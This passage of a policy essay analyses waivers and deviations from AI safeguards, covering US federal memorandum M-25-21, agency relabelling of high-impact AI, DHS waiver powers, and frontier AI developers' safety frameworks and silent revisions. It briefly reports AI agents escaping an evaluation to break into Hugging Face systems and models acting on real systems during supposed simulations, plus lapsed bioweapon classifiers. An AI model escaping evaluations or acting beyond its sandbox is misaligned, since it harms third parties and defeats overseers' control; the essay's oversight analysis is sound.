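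Publication can also discourage companies from declaring departures. In the earlier example, suppose inspectors detect half of all improper reclassifications, which makes the 30-unit waiver the cheapest option. If bad publicity raises the cost of a waiver by 15, to 45, a silent breach at 40 becomes cheaper than the waiver.

The regulator can counter this by also publicising the breaches it catches. OSHA, for example, issues press releases about workplaces that broke its rules, partly to expose them to public scrutiny (Heese and Leonelli, 2025, *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*). If such publicity adds 50 to the penalty for a silent breach, its expected cost rises to 20% of 250, or 50, and the waiver is the cheapest option again.

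There is little direct evidence on how much secrecy encourages candour. Some US states give companies immunity from penalties for violations they report, and some let them keep their internal environmental audits out of court. *Turning Themselves In* found some evidence that immunity encouraged disclosure, but no evidence that protecting audit documents did. Companies may therefore care more about punishment than about secrecy, though this finding concerns keeping documents out of court and may not apply to keeping them out of the newspapers.

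Security is a stronger reason to withhold some details. Publishing the fact that a chemical plant's alarm will not work until June could help a saboteur. The authority could immediately publish the requirement, the general reason, the approver and the end date, and withhold the location and technical details until the plant has repaired the alarm. Companies will be tempted to call embarrassing facts sensitive, so an independent auditor should see the full record and check that each omission is justified.

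## Waivers for AI used by the US government

A US government agency can get a waiver from a safeguard on its own AI systems from one of its own officials, whereas Zoox had to persuade an outside regulator before it could run a commercial robotaxi service without a brake pedal. The rules are in the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum better known as M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued it on 3 April 2025. Agencies had a year to put the safeguards in place or stop using any AI that lacked them.

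When the year ended, agencies had disclosed hardly any waivers. Several had decided instead that some of their systems did not need the safeguards.

### Which systems need safeguards

The safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. M-25-21 also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreign visitors, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants.

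An agency must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use:

- Test the system before deploying it.
- Write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data and possible harms. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
- Monitor the system for harmful effects.
- Train the people who operate it.
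- Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- Give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
- Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

If a high-impact use does not meet these requirements, the agency must safely discontinue it.

### Waivers, labels and pilots

Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice. The officer must assess the risks of the particular system and conclude in writing that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground might apply if testing a sepsis alarm at a veterans' hospital meant switching it off on a ward that relied on it.

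The second ground is a kind of hardship test, based on disruption to the agency's work rather than financial cost to a company. It is looser than the nuclear rule because M-25-21 does not limit the added risk or require a compensating measure for a waiver.

An agency can also avoid the safeguards by finding that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, or by running the use as a pilot.

| | Waiver | Finding of "not high-impact" | Pilot |
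|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing | The chief AI officer |
| What the agency must show | A risk assessment and one of the two grounds | That the use does not meet the definition | Limited scale and duration |
| Later review | Every year, and after significant changes | Only if the chief AI officer chooses | None specified |
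| Report to OMB | Within 30 days | On request | None specified |
| Public summary with reasons | Yes, as far as law and policy allow | Yes, as far as law and policy allow | None specified |
| Safeguards that still apply | All those not waived | None | All those that are practicable |

Of the options, a waiver takes the most work and gives the least relief, since it usually leaves most of the safeguards in force. An agency that compared the options by how much work they take, like the company in the previous section, would probably start with the label.

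### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. Both memoranda allow waivers on the same two grounds and from the same official, so waivers are about as difficult to obtain as before. M-24-10 was much stricter about changing a label. Only the chief AI officer could find that a use in a presumed category did not need the safeguards, and the officer had to base this on a documented risk assessment, tell OMB within 30 days and certify every year that the finding was still valid.

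M-24-10 also let OMB give an agency that could not comply in time one extension of up to a year. M-25-21 has no extensions but added the exemption for pilots. M-24-10 required agencies to test whether AI that affected people's rights worked worse for some demographic groups, and to notify people when its use led to a decision against them. M-25-21 does not separately require either, though its impact assessments still cover unlawful discrimination.

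### The deadline of 3 April 2026

FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined 20 agencies' compliance plans and found that most described a waiver process. No agency said it had approved one.

After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* combines their answers with their published inventories of AI uses.

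| Agency | Position soon after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Reported proper guardrails for its one high-impact use, but listed the monitoring plan and independent review as unfinished |
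| State | Retired one high-impact use and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact, and had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had published no updated inventory |

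The one waiver FedScoop describes is also at the Energy Department. Los Alamos National Laboratory has a tool that searches documents for lessons from earlier work, and the chief AI officer waived the tool's independent review. But the department lists the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed no waiver. The department may have changed the label after granting the waiver or chosen to apply the safeguards anyway, or one of the two entries may be a mistake.

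### Homeland Security and Justice

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made heavy use of the power to relabel even before the deadline. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reports that in January 2026 the department listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not". It had taken almost half of these 97 uses out of the stricter category. One of those it took out was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that the tool produced only address data and that this data was not a principal basis for any decision.

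DHS updated its AI inventory in July, three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the border agency downgraded a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity without giving a reason and deleted the entries describing its safeguards. DHS gave a reason for downgrading a visa database that uses facial recognition, calling it an advanced search function. It upgraded one use, a screening tool for airport security, to high-impact.

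Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to pilot status, although it had been operational since September 2025. ICE gave no reason and deleted the tool's safeguard entries, which had all read "in-progress". A genuine pilot must be small and temporary, and the change of status does not show that this one is either. ICE also retired two high-impact uses, a tool for screening CVs and a score predicting whether immigrants would abscond. The rule may have prompted these retirements, but ICE could have had other reasons.

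The Justice Department had still not published an update by August. The FBI, which is part of the department, listed nine deployed high-impact uses in January and had not completed the required practices for any of them. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the FBI now has 139 approved uses, compared with 50 in the January inventory. The FBI plans to include the others in its next annual inventory. Until then, outsiders cannot check how it has labelled them or whether it has granted any waivers.

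### What makes AI "a principal basis"

Most of the disputed labels depend on the phrase "a principal basis". Agencies often argue that a person makes the decision and the AI only helps. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) calls this defence a fallacy. M-25-21 does not settle the matter, because it allows a use to be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". The "a" in "a principal basis" also implies that a decision can have more than one.

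In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised other agencies that most AI uses in hiring are not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision. OPM acknowledged that human oversight alone does not exempt a use. Its chief information officer said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating all AI in hiring as high-impact.

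Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, generally welcomed the clearer instructions. But he told FedScoop that the safeguards might not cover a tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them, even though such a tool could strongly affect who gets a job.

Suppose an AI system scores 500 job applications and an official independently reviews only the 50 with the highest scores. The score alone eliminates the other 450 applicants, so by OPM's reasoning the tool should count as high-impact for them. An agency that looked only at the people it hired would miss this.

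A label can also become wrong when staffing changes. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department considers it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop because of cuts. If an agency has exempted a tool because staff check its output, that reason no longer holds once staff don't have time to check. M-25-21 requires agencies to reassess a waiver when conditions change significantly, but doesn't require them to reassess a finding that a use is not high-impact.

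### Why there are so few waivers

Good compliance is part of the explanation, since an agency that follows every practice needs no waiver. Labor and Veterans Affairs say they have complied. But the Environmental Protection Agency kept a high-impact use in service with some requirements unmet. It should have stopped the use or obtained a waiver, and FedScoop reports neither. M-25-21 sets no penalty for continuing such a use, so breaching the requirements without a waiver may be less trouble than obtaining one, which an official must justify to OMB and the public.

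Some of the new labels are probably honest corrections. Copilot is a general office assistant, and drafting an email or summarising a meeting rarely decides anyone's rights. The high-impact category was also new, so agencies could easily have applied it too widely at first.

Other changes look more like avoidance of the safety standards. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* found that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had put only two of its nearly 450 uses in the high-impact category, and neither was yet in operation. In 2024, HHS listed a tool that would help prioritise reports about the safety of children who had left its care, and labelled the tool as affecting rights or safety. A very similar entry for 2025 no longer mentions prioritising and is labelled not high-impact. HHS may have removed that function from the tool, or only from the description.

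Government-wide totals don't resolve the question. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses and another 110 that were presumed high-impact until agencies determined otherwise. High-impact uses were therefore about 12% of the total, down from roughly 16% for the equivalent categories in 2024, according to FedScoop. But NASA listed 425 uses, many of them research projects it had not previously reported, and only one was high-impact. Without NASA, the share would be about 14%. Agencies also relabelled presumed high-impact uses far more often than they disclosed waivers, but all 110 determinations could be correct.

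Better evidence would come from how people use the tools. For the HHS tool, an auditor could compare the software before and after the label changed and check whether it still ranks reports about children. For a tool that depends on human review, the auditor could insert wrong outputs in a controlled test and see how often officials catch them. If officials almost always accept the system's outputs, those outputs are probably a principal basis for their decisions.

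It would also help to know whether agencies kept the safeguards after changing a tool's label. An agency that had honestly corrected a label would have little reason to discard completed tests, so the entries that the border agency erased deserve an explanation. Labels that changed just before the deadline while the tool stayed the same also deserve one.

OMB could also have independent reviewers classify a random sample of the 110 uses without seeing the agencies' decisions. A sample of 30 would easily be enough to tell a 10% error rate (about three wrong labels) from a 50% error rate (about 15). The reviewers should also sample uses that agencies never presumed to be high-impact, because those have had even less scrutiny.

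Agencies' inspectors general could do some of this work. In April, the Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general found in September that it needed better classifications for such uses. This doesn't show that any particular label was wrong, but it is a reason to be less confident in the agency's April report.

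Checking that an inventory is complete is a weaker test. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' early inventories. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that GAO found the required information in DHS's January 2026 inventory, but that the entries give little detail about how immigration tools perform. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS has failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

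### An approver who promotes AI

M-25-21 directs each agency to appoint a chief AI officer to "champion" its AI goals and promote adoption. The same officer grants waivers, certifies pilots, maintains the inventory and oversees compliance. An agency may give the post to its chief information officer, as DHS did in 2025, and that officer may already be responsible for getting new systems running. The Shuttle programme had a similar conflict between meeting its launch schedule and deciding on waivers.

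The conflict predates M-25-21, since M-24-10 also made chief AI officers responsible for both promoting AI and managing its risks. One argument for combining the roles is that the officer knows the agency's systems. Another is that a scandal over a harmful tool would set back adoption, which gives an officer who promotes AI a reason to manage its risks. Very few waivers are publicly known, so there is no evidence that these officers grant them too freely.

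The checks on the officer are weak. The officer must coordinate with other relevant officials before granting a waiver but does not need their agreement. OMB receives a report but is also pressing agencies to adopt AI faster. Independent review of an impact assessment could provide a real check, but the officer can waive the review, as happened at Los Alamos. Requiring a second signature from the agency's privacy or civil rights office, like the safety signature at NASA's Armstrong centre, would be a modest improvement.

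The chief AI officer's conflict of interest may matter more in deciding which uses are high-impact than in granting waivers. The officer can overrule a finding that a use is not high-impact, but doing so delays a tool that the officer is supposed to promote. M-25-21 also does not require the official who made the finding to be independent, so that official may work for the office that wants to use the tool.

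### Wider waiver powers at Homeland Security

In September 2026 DHS expanded its chief AI officer's powers, allowing the officer to waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. One prohibition bars staff from relying solely on AI output to arrest someone or deny them government benefits. To grant a waiver, the officer must consult other officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons. A waiver cannot override the law, regulations or government-wide policy, so M-25-21 still applies wherever it covers the system.

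Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that the waiver power comes with no independent review, public notice or expiry date. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he told FedScoop in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects any competent chief AI officer could write a justification explaining away a conflict with other policies.

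DHS now lets one official waive its own prohibitions, even though a prohibition is the strictest kind of requirement. No use of this power is publicly known, and some of the prohibitions may also exist in law, which the official cannot waive. The department could instead have kept a short list of prohibitions that nobody may waive, as MISRA does with its mandatory coding rules.

### National security systems and weapons

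M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from its high-impact safeguards, and the Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory. The DHS directive does cover DHS's own national security systems and intelligence offices. If the DHS chief AI officer waives a requirement there, M-25-21 does not require DHS to report the waiver to OMB or publish a summary, so the public might never learn of it.

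For weapons, the main Pentagon policy is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Its January 2023 version requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review, but not the legal review of the weapon. The deputy secretary outranks the officials whose review is waived, unlike a chief AI officer who waives a practice for a tool that the officer also promotes. But urgency is a risky reason for a waiver, because commanders are most likely to claim it when they have the least time for testing.

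The directive also exempts some types of weapon from the senior review, including certain human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks. Developers who can place a new weapon in that category do not need a waiver.

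## Recorded deviations in AI developers' safety frameworks

The companies that build the most capable AI models each publish a frontier safety framework, in which they explain how they will assess and limit severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Each company writes its own framework, judges its own compliance, and can waive a safeguard or change the text. A US agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard, but cannot rewrite the memorandum that requires it.

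A company can openly depart from its framework by recording a deviation, by relying on a clause about its competitors' conduct, or by amending the framework. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has rules for all three. It amended its framework in February 2026 to drop its best-known promise.

### The pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, traces how the wording changed. Under version 2.0, if a model needed stricter safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level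 of assurance. This equivalence test was like the one for workplace variances, except that the company itself decided whether its measures met the test.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework required the company to pause training in some circumstances until stricter security was in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that requirement.

The current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following those recommendations if other developers do not. Anthropic's reasoning is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this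 situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with TIME magazine that Anthropic dropped its flagship safety pledge. He argues that, for outsiders, the old rules were mainly meant to make Anthropic do what it had agreed even if that became expensive, or at least admit that it had not. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic believes the new version still serves other purposes, such as pushing the company to get safety work done, but Mowshowitz doubts this as well.

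Anthropic's argument supports a narrower change than the one it made. The company could have kept the pledge and let the board waive it, with published reasons, if reckless competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic would then have had to show that they were. A defender could reply that dropping a promise is more honest than keeping one the company expects to waive. Anthropic also says it would still strongly consider pausing if its models made a pause necessary.

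### Keep to the description or report the change

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months describing what its models can do, its safeguards and the remaining risk. After describing a safeguard, the company must either keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in a later Risk Report. It should also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk, but this condition does not cover temporary changes.

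This is a form of comply or explain, but British companies must explain departures from a fixed list of provisions, while Anthropic decides which of its deviations are noteworthy. Each report also describes the position on a date up to 30 days before publication, so if a safeguard lapsed the day after that date, readers might not learn of it for about seven months.

Anthropic's policy requires it to discuss what its deviations mean for overall risk. The policy does not require other details that would make a record easy to audit, such as the reason, the approver, any compensating measure and an end date.

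No one has to approve a deviation in advance. The approval rules apply to Risk Reports and to the policy itself.

| Decision | Who approves it | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Deviating from a safeguard described in a Risk Report | Nobody specified | The public, usually in a later Risk Report, if the deviation is noteworthy |
| A Risk Report and the plans that depend on it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, after approval |
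| A Risk Report that relies heavily on the danger from other companies' models | The board and the trust as well | The public, in the report |
| An amendment to the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The public, by the date it takes effect |

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the company's directors, must approve a Risk Report if the "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The argument is that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. If Anthropic uses it to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, the company must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This process is the closest thing in the policy to a waiver, because it combines a stated ground,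 published reasons and approval from people who do not run the company day to day.

Anthropic employees can report suspected noncompliance, anonymously if they prefer, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. The company must investigate promptly, document its findings and update the board every quarter, even about reports it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but telling the public is optional. The updated procedure that Anthropic published in March 2026 also lets staff ask informally whether something might violate the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

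Who receives complaints matters because the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves deployments and interprets the policy. An agency's chief AI officer has a similar conflict of interest. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it.

About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report has a section on deviations without checking whether that section omits any. The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the review's results.

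Outside review of a Risk Report's reasoning is a separate process, compulsory only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, though the trust can request a review at any time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument in February that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, a problem that a purely procedural review would probably have missed. The finding does not mean that the risk was high.

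### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

Anthropic also has to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals with target dates. The company promises to grade its progress in public and to try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot meet it.

Anthropic's log of changes to the roadmap contains both successes and retreats.

| Goal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Explore extreme security measures, such as isolated computer networks | On 5 May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline from 15 May to 30 September. In October it said it had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts, though it had not focused on matching physical security. |
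| Build an automated system that finds weaknesses in its safeguards better than outside testers do | Anthropic finished ahead of the January 2027 target. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. |
| Improve how long it keeps data for safety purposes | Anthropic completed an internal report, then decided not to set a follow-up goal with a date. |
| Uphold Claude's constitution, which describes how the models should behave | Anthropic retired the goal in its current form. It had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. |

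Each entry gives a reason. For example, Anthropic postponed the security project to work on more routine security improvements first. This explanation is more informative than many that British companies give, but Anthropic gave it ten days before the deadline, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company changed its priorities or was going to miss the date anyway.

### Eleven months without a filter

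In October 2024 Anthropic published its first four shortfalls, all minor. They included a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, because rushed tests were of lower quality. It also rewrote the policy to deal with two of the other shortfalls. These changes may have been sensible, but they show how easily a company that controls its own standard can change it after failing to meet it.

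The Risk Report of 14 August 2026 disclosed a much more serious deviation. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, to stop people using its models to develop biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about.

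The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers never received the conversations that the classifiers should have flagged.

Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, examine everything the users had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make a model misbehave, and 62 came from other users. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the exercise transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. This conclusion depends heavily on how well Claude Sonnet 5 detects dangerous requests. Anthropic could test that by planting known dangerous requests among the transcripts and counting how many it flags.

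Anthropic's February Risk Report had headings for changes to its safeguards, but it omitted one gap because the company had overlooked it. Anthropic now says the report failed to consider the feedback platforms, and has corrected its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". It also now thinks other similar problems are more likely to exist.

The August report describes a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use the models. The access stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic closed the access within a day of learning about it.

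None of these failures was a waiver, because nobody weighed the risk of turning off the filters and decided to accept it. The reporting clause revealed the failures afterwards but could not control them while they were happening.

Outsiders also prompted some of the discoveries. Anthropic learned about the API key from an outside tip. Its models had acted on real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations, and it began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, says that the earliest of these incidents took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company is building controls to stop staff from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards than it has described. Unlike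 later reports, such controls would prevent some deviations.

Still, Anthropic disclosed a great deal that embarrassed it. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of Risk Reports, because this one revealed alarming information that Anthropic did not have to publish. He adds that this assumes the company is not omitting the worst.

To check the draft for omissions and misrepresentations, Anthropic gave Mythos 5, another of its models, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to compare the draft with what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the model's output described the section it reviewed as largely faithful but part of it as too reassuring, and criticized Anthropic for redacting an entire incident that could have been included in less detail. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. A model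 reviewing its own developer's account of similar models is not independent, but it can read far more internal records than a human auditor could.

### Clauses about competitors

Some frameworks change a company's obligations according to what its competitors do. The table lists the relevant clauses in Anthropic's policy and those Zhu identifies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Framework | Trigger | Effect |
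|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4, when it is ahead | It has, or will very soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | It must delay work until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic 3.4, when competitors are careful | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained | It must match or exceed their overall safety, and delay work until it does |
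| Anthropic 3.4, when one competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard reduces risk significantly more and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | It must make a significant effort to match the result, but need not delay |
| OpenAI version 2 | Another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its own safeguards |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | The company is deciding whether to deploy a model | It may consider how much risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose |

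OpenAI has a requirement that it may relax if a competitor is careless. Anthropic accepts a binding requirement to pause only if it is ahead or its competitors are careful. Each company judges whether its own condition has been met, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell.

OpenAI's clause has conditions that resemble a waiver procedure. When OpenAI announced version 2 in April 2025, it said it would first confirm that the risk had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge any adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

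The marginal-risk argument is a problem because several companies can use it at once. Suppose three companies each offer a model that would help a terrorist equally well. If one withdraws its model, the terrorist can use another, so each company can truthfully say that it adds almost no risk. But if all three withdrew their models, the risk would fall sharply. As with Space Shuttle waivers, someone needs to consider the risks together, but nobody has the authority to do so across AI companies.

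Zhu lists several other changes that gave the two companies more freedom. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set one danger level at a substantial acceleration in AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", which makes it harder to tell when a model has reached that level. Version 3.0 also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a model derived from one below the "High" danger level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

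In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zhu's study, published that September, includes no labelled version of OpenAI's framework later than version 2, so it cannot show how the incident affected the company's promises.

### Counting the changes nobody announced

An auditor who reads only the latest version of a company's amended framework treats every weakened promise as the normal standard. Zhu measured how much a reader could learn about the changes between versions from the developers' own announcements. The study collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven companies.

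The comparison produced a list of 710 commitments. Zhu matched each commitment in the older version with its counterpart in the newer one and noted any new ones. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result. Zhu then looked for each material change in the changelog, announcement or marked-up text the developer had published.

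| Result | Example | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta replaced its ban on releasing "high" risk models with permission to release them if safeguards reduce the risk enough | The changelog gives both the old rule and the new one |
| Partly announced | Microsoft changed the review of its framework from every six months to every twelve | The changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not in which direction |
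| Silent | OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation | None of the changelog's 12 items mentions it |

Four of the pairs were from xAI, which published no account of its changes. The other eight contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and left 118 silent. Zhu's strict standard counts a partial announcement as silent, and the lenient standard does not:

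strict rate = (134 + 118) ÷ 392 ≈ 64%

lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 ≈ 30%

Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about the move from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its safety framework, including a long explanation of why it was loosening its promises. Yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent under the strict standard, and 27 were silent under the lenient one. One of the silent changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

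Some companies changed a document without changing its version number. Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 with one that no longer covered models that match but do not surpass the most advanced ones, so two people who read version 1.1 could have seen different commitments.

### Mostly weaker, and more vaguely announced

Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. If 173 new commitments are also counted, the share falls to slightly less than half of all material changes. The 75% figure alone would therefore give too bleak a picture, although new commitments do not necessarily make up for lost ones.

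Under the strict standard, developers did not disclose 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance if the changes are independent, but changes within one revision usually are not. The gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions, though some of those seven contained only a few strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the gap nearly disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings undisclosed. Developers therefore omitted weakenings only slightly more often than strengthenings, but they more often described weakenings too vaguely for a reader to know what had become weaker.

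The main limitation is that AI models did most of the coding and no human coded independently of Zhu. Claude models made the first pass, repeated it three times and did later checks, while Zhu wrote the rules and settled disputes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material, but less well on whether the developer had announced it, with an agreement score of about 0.6. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 for even a tentative conclusion.

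The lenient figure is especially sensitive to judgement. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, mainly because Zhu reclassified many changes from silent to partly announced. The strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates were lower when Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, at 49% (strict) and 20% (lenient).

The study also does not compare these frameworks with other safety standards, whose revisions might be just as hard to follow. It measures changes in wording, and a weaker promise does not always mean a less safe model. For example, a company may drop a test because it has found a better one.

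### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Rules in the EU and California already require developers to account for changes, but not to list them one by one.

An entry for Anthropic's October 2024 change could be this short: "We will run full tests every six months instead of every three. This is weaker because tests are less frequent. We found that the shorter interval led to rushed work." The company would have to write 86 such entries for version 3.0, which is a modest amount of work compared with the 14,000 words it published.

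Anthropic has published redlines, marked-up copies that show every alteration, for five revisions of its safety policy, though not for version 3.0. Zhu examined the redline for version 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries omitted two of them. But a redline also marks trivial edits, so readers still have to work out which changes matter and whether they weaken the policy.

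Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document, and Zhu found that the company had withdrawn three earlier versions of that document. Readers can see Anthropic's list of what changed, but the list is not useful because they cannot check it against the old text.

A developer could also comply in form alone, by calling a weakening a clarification or deciding that it is not material. An outside reviewer could compare the two texts to find changes missing from the list, which would be much easier than finding undeclared deviations inside a company. The duty would not address those internal deviations, and comparing published texts could not have caught the missing biological filter.

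### Is this normalization of deviance?

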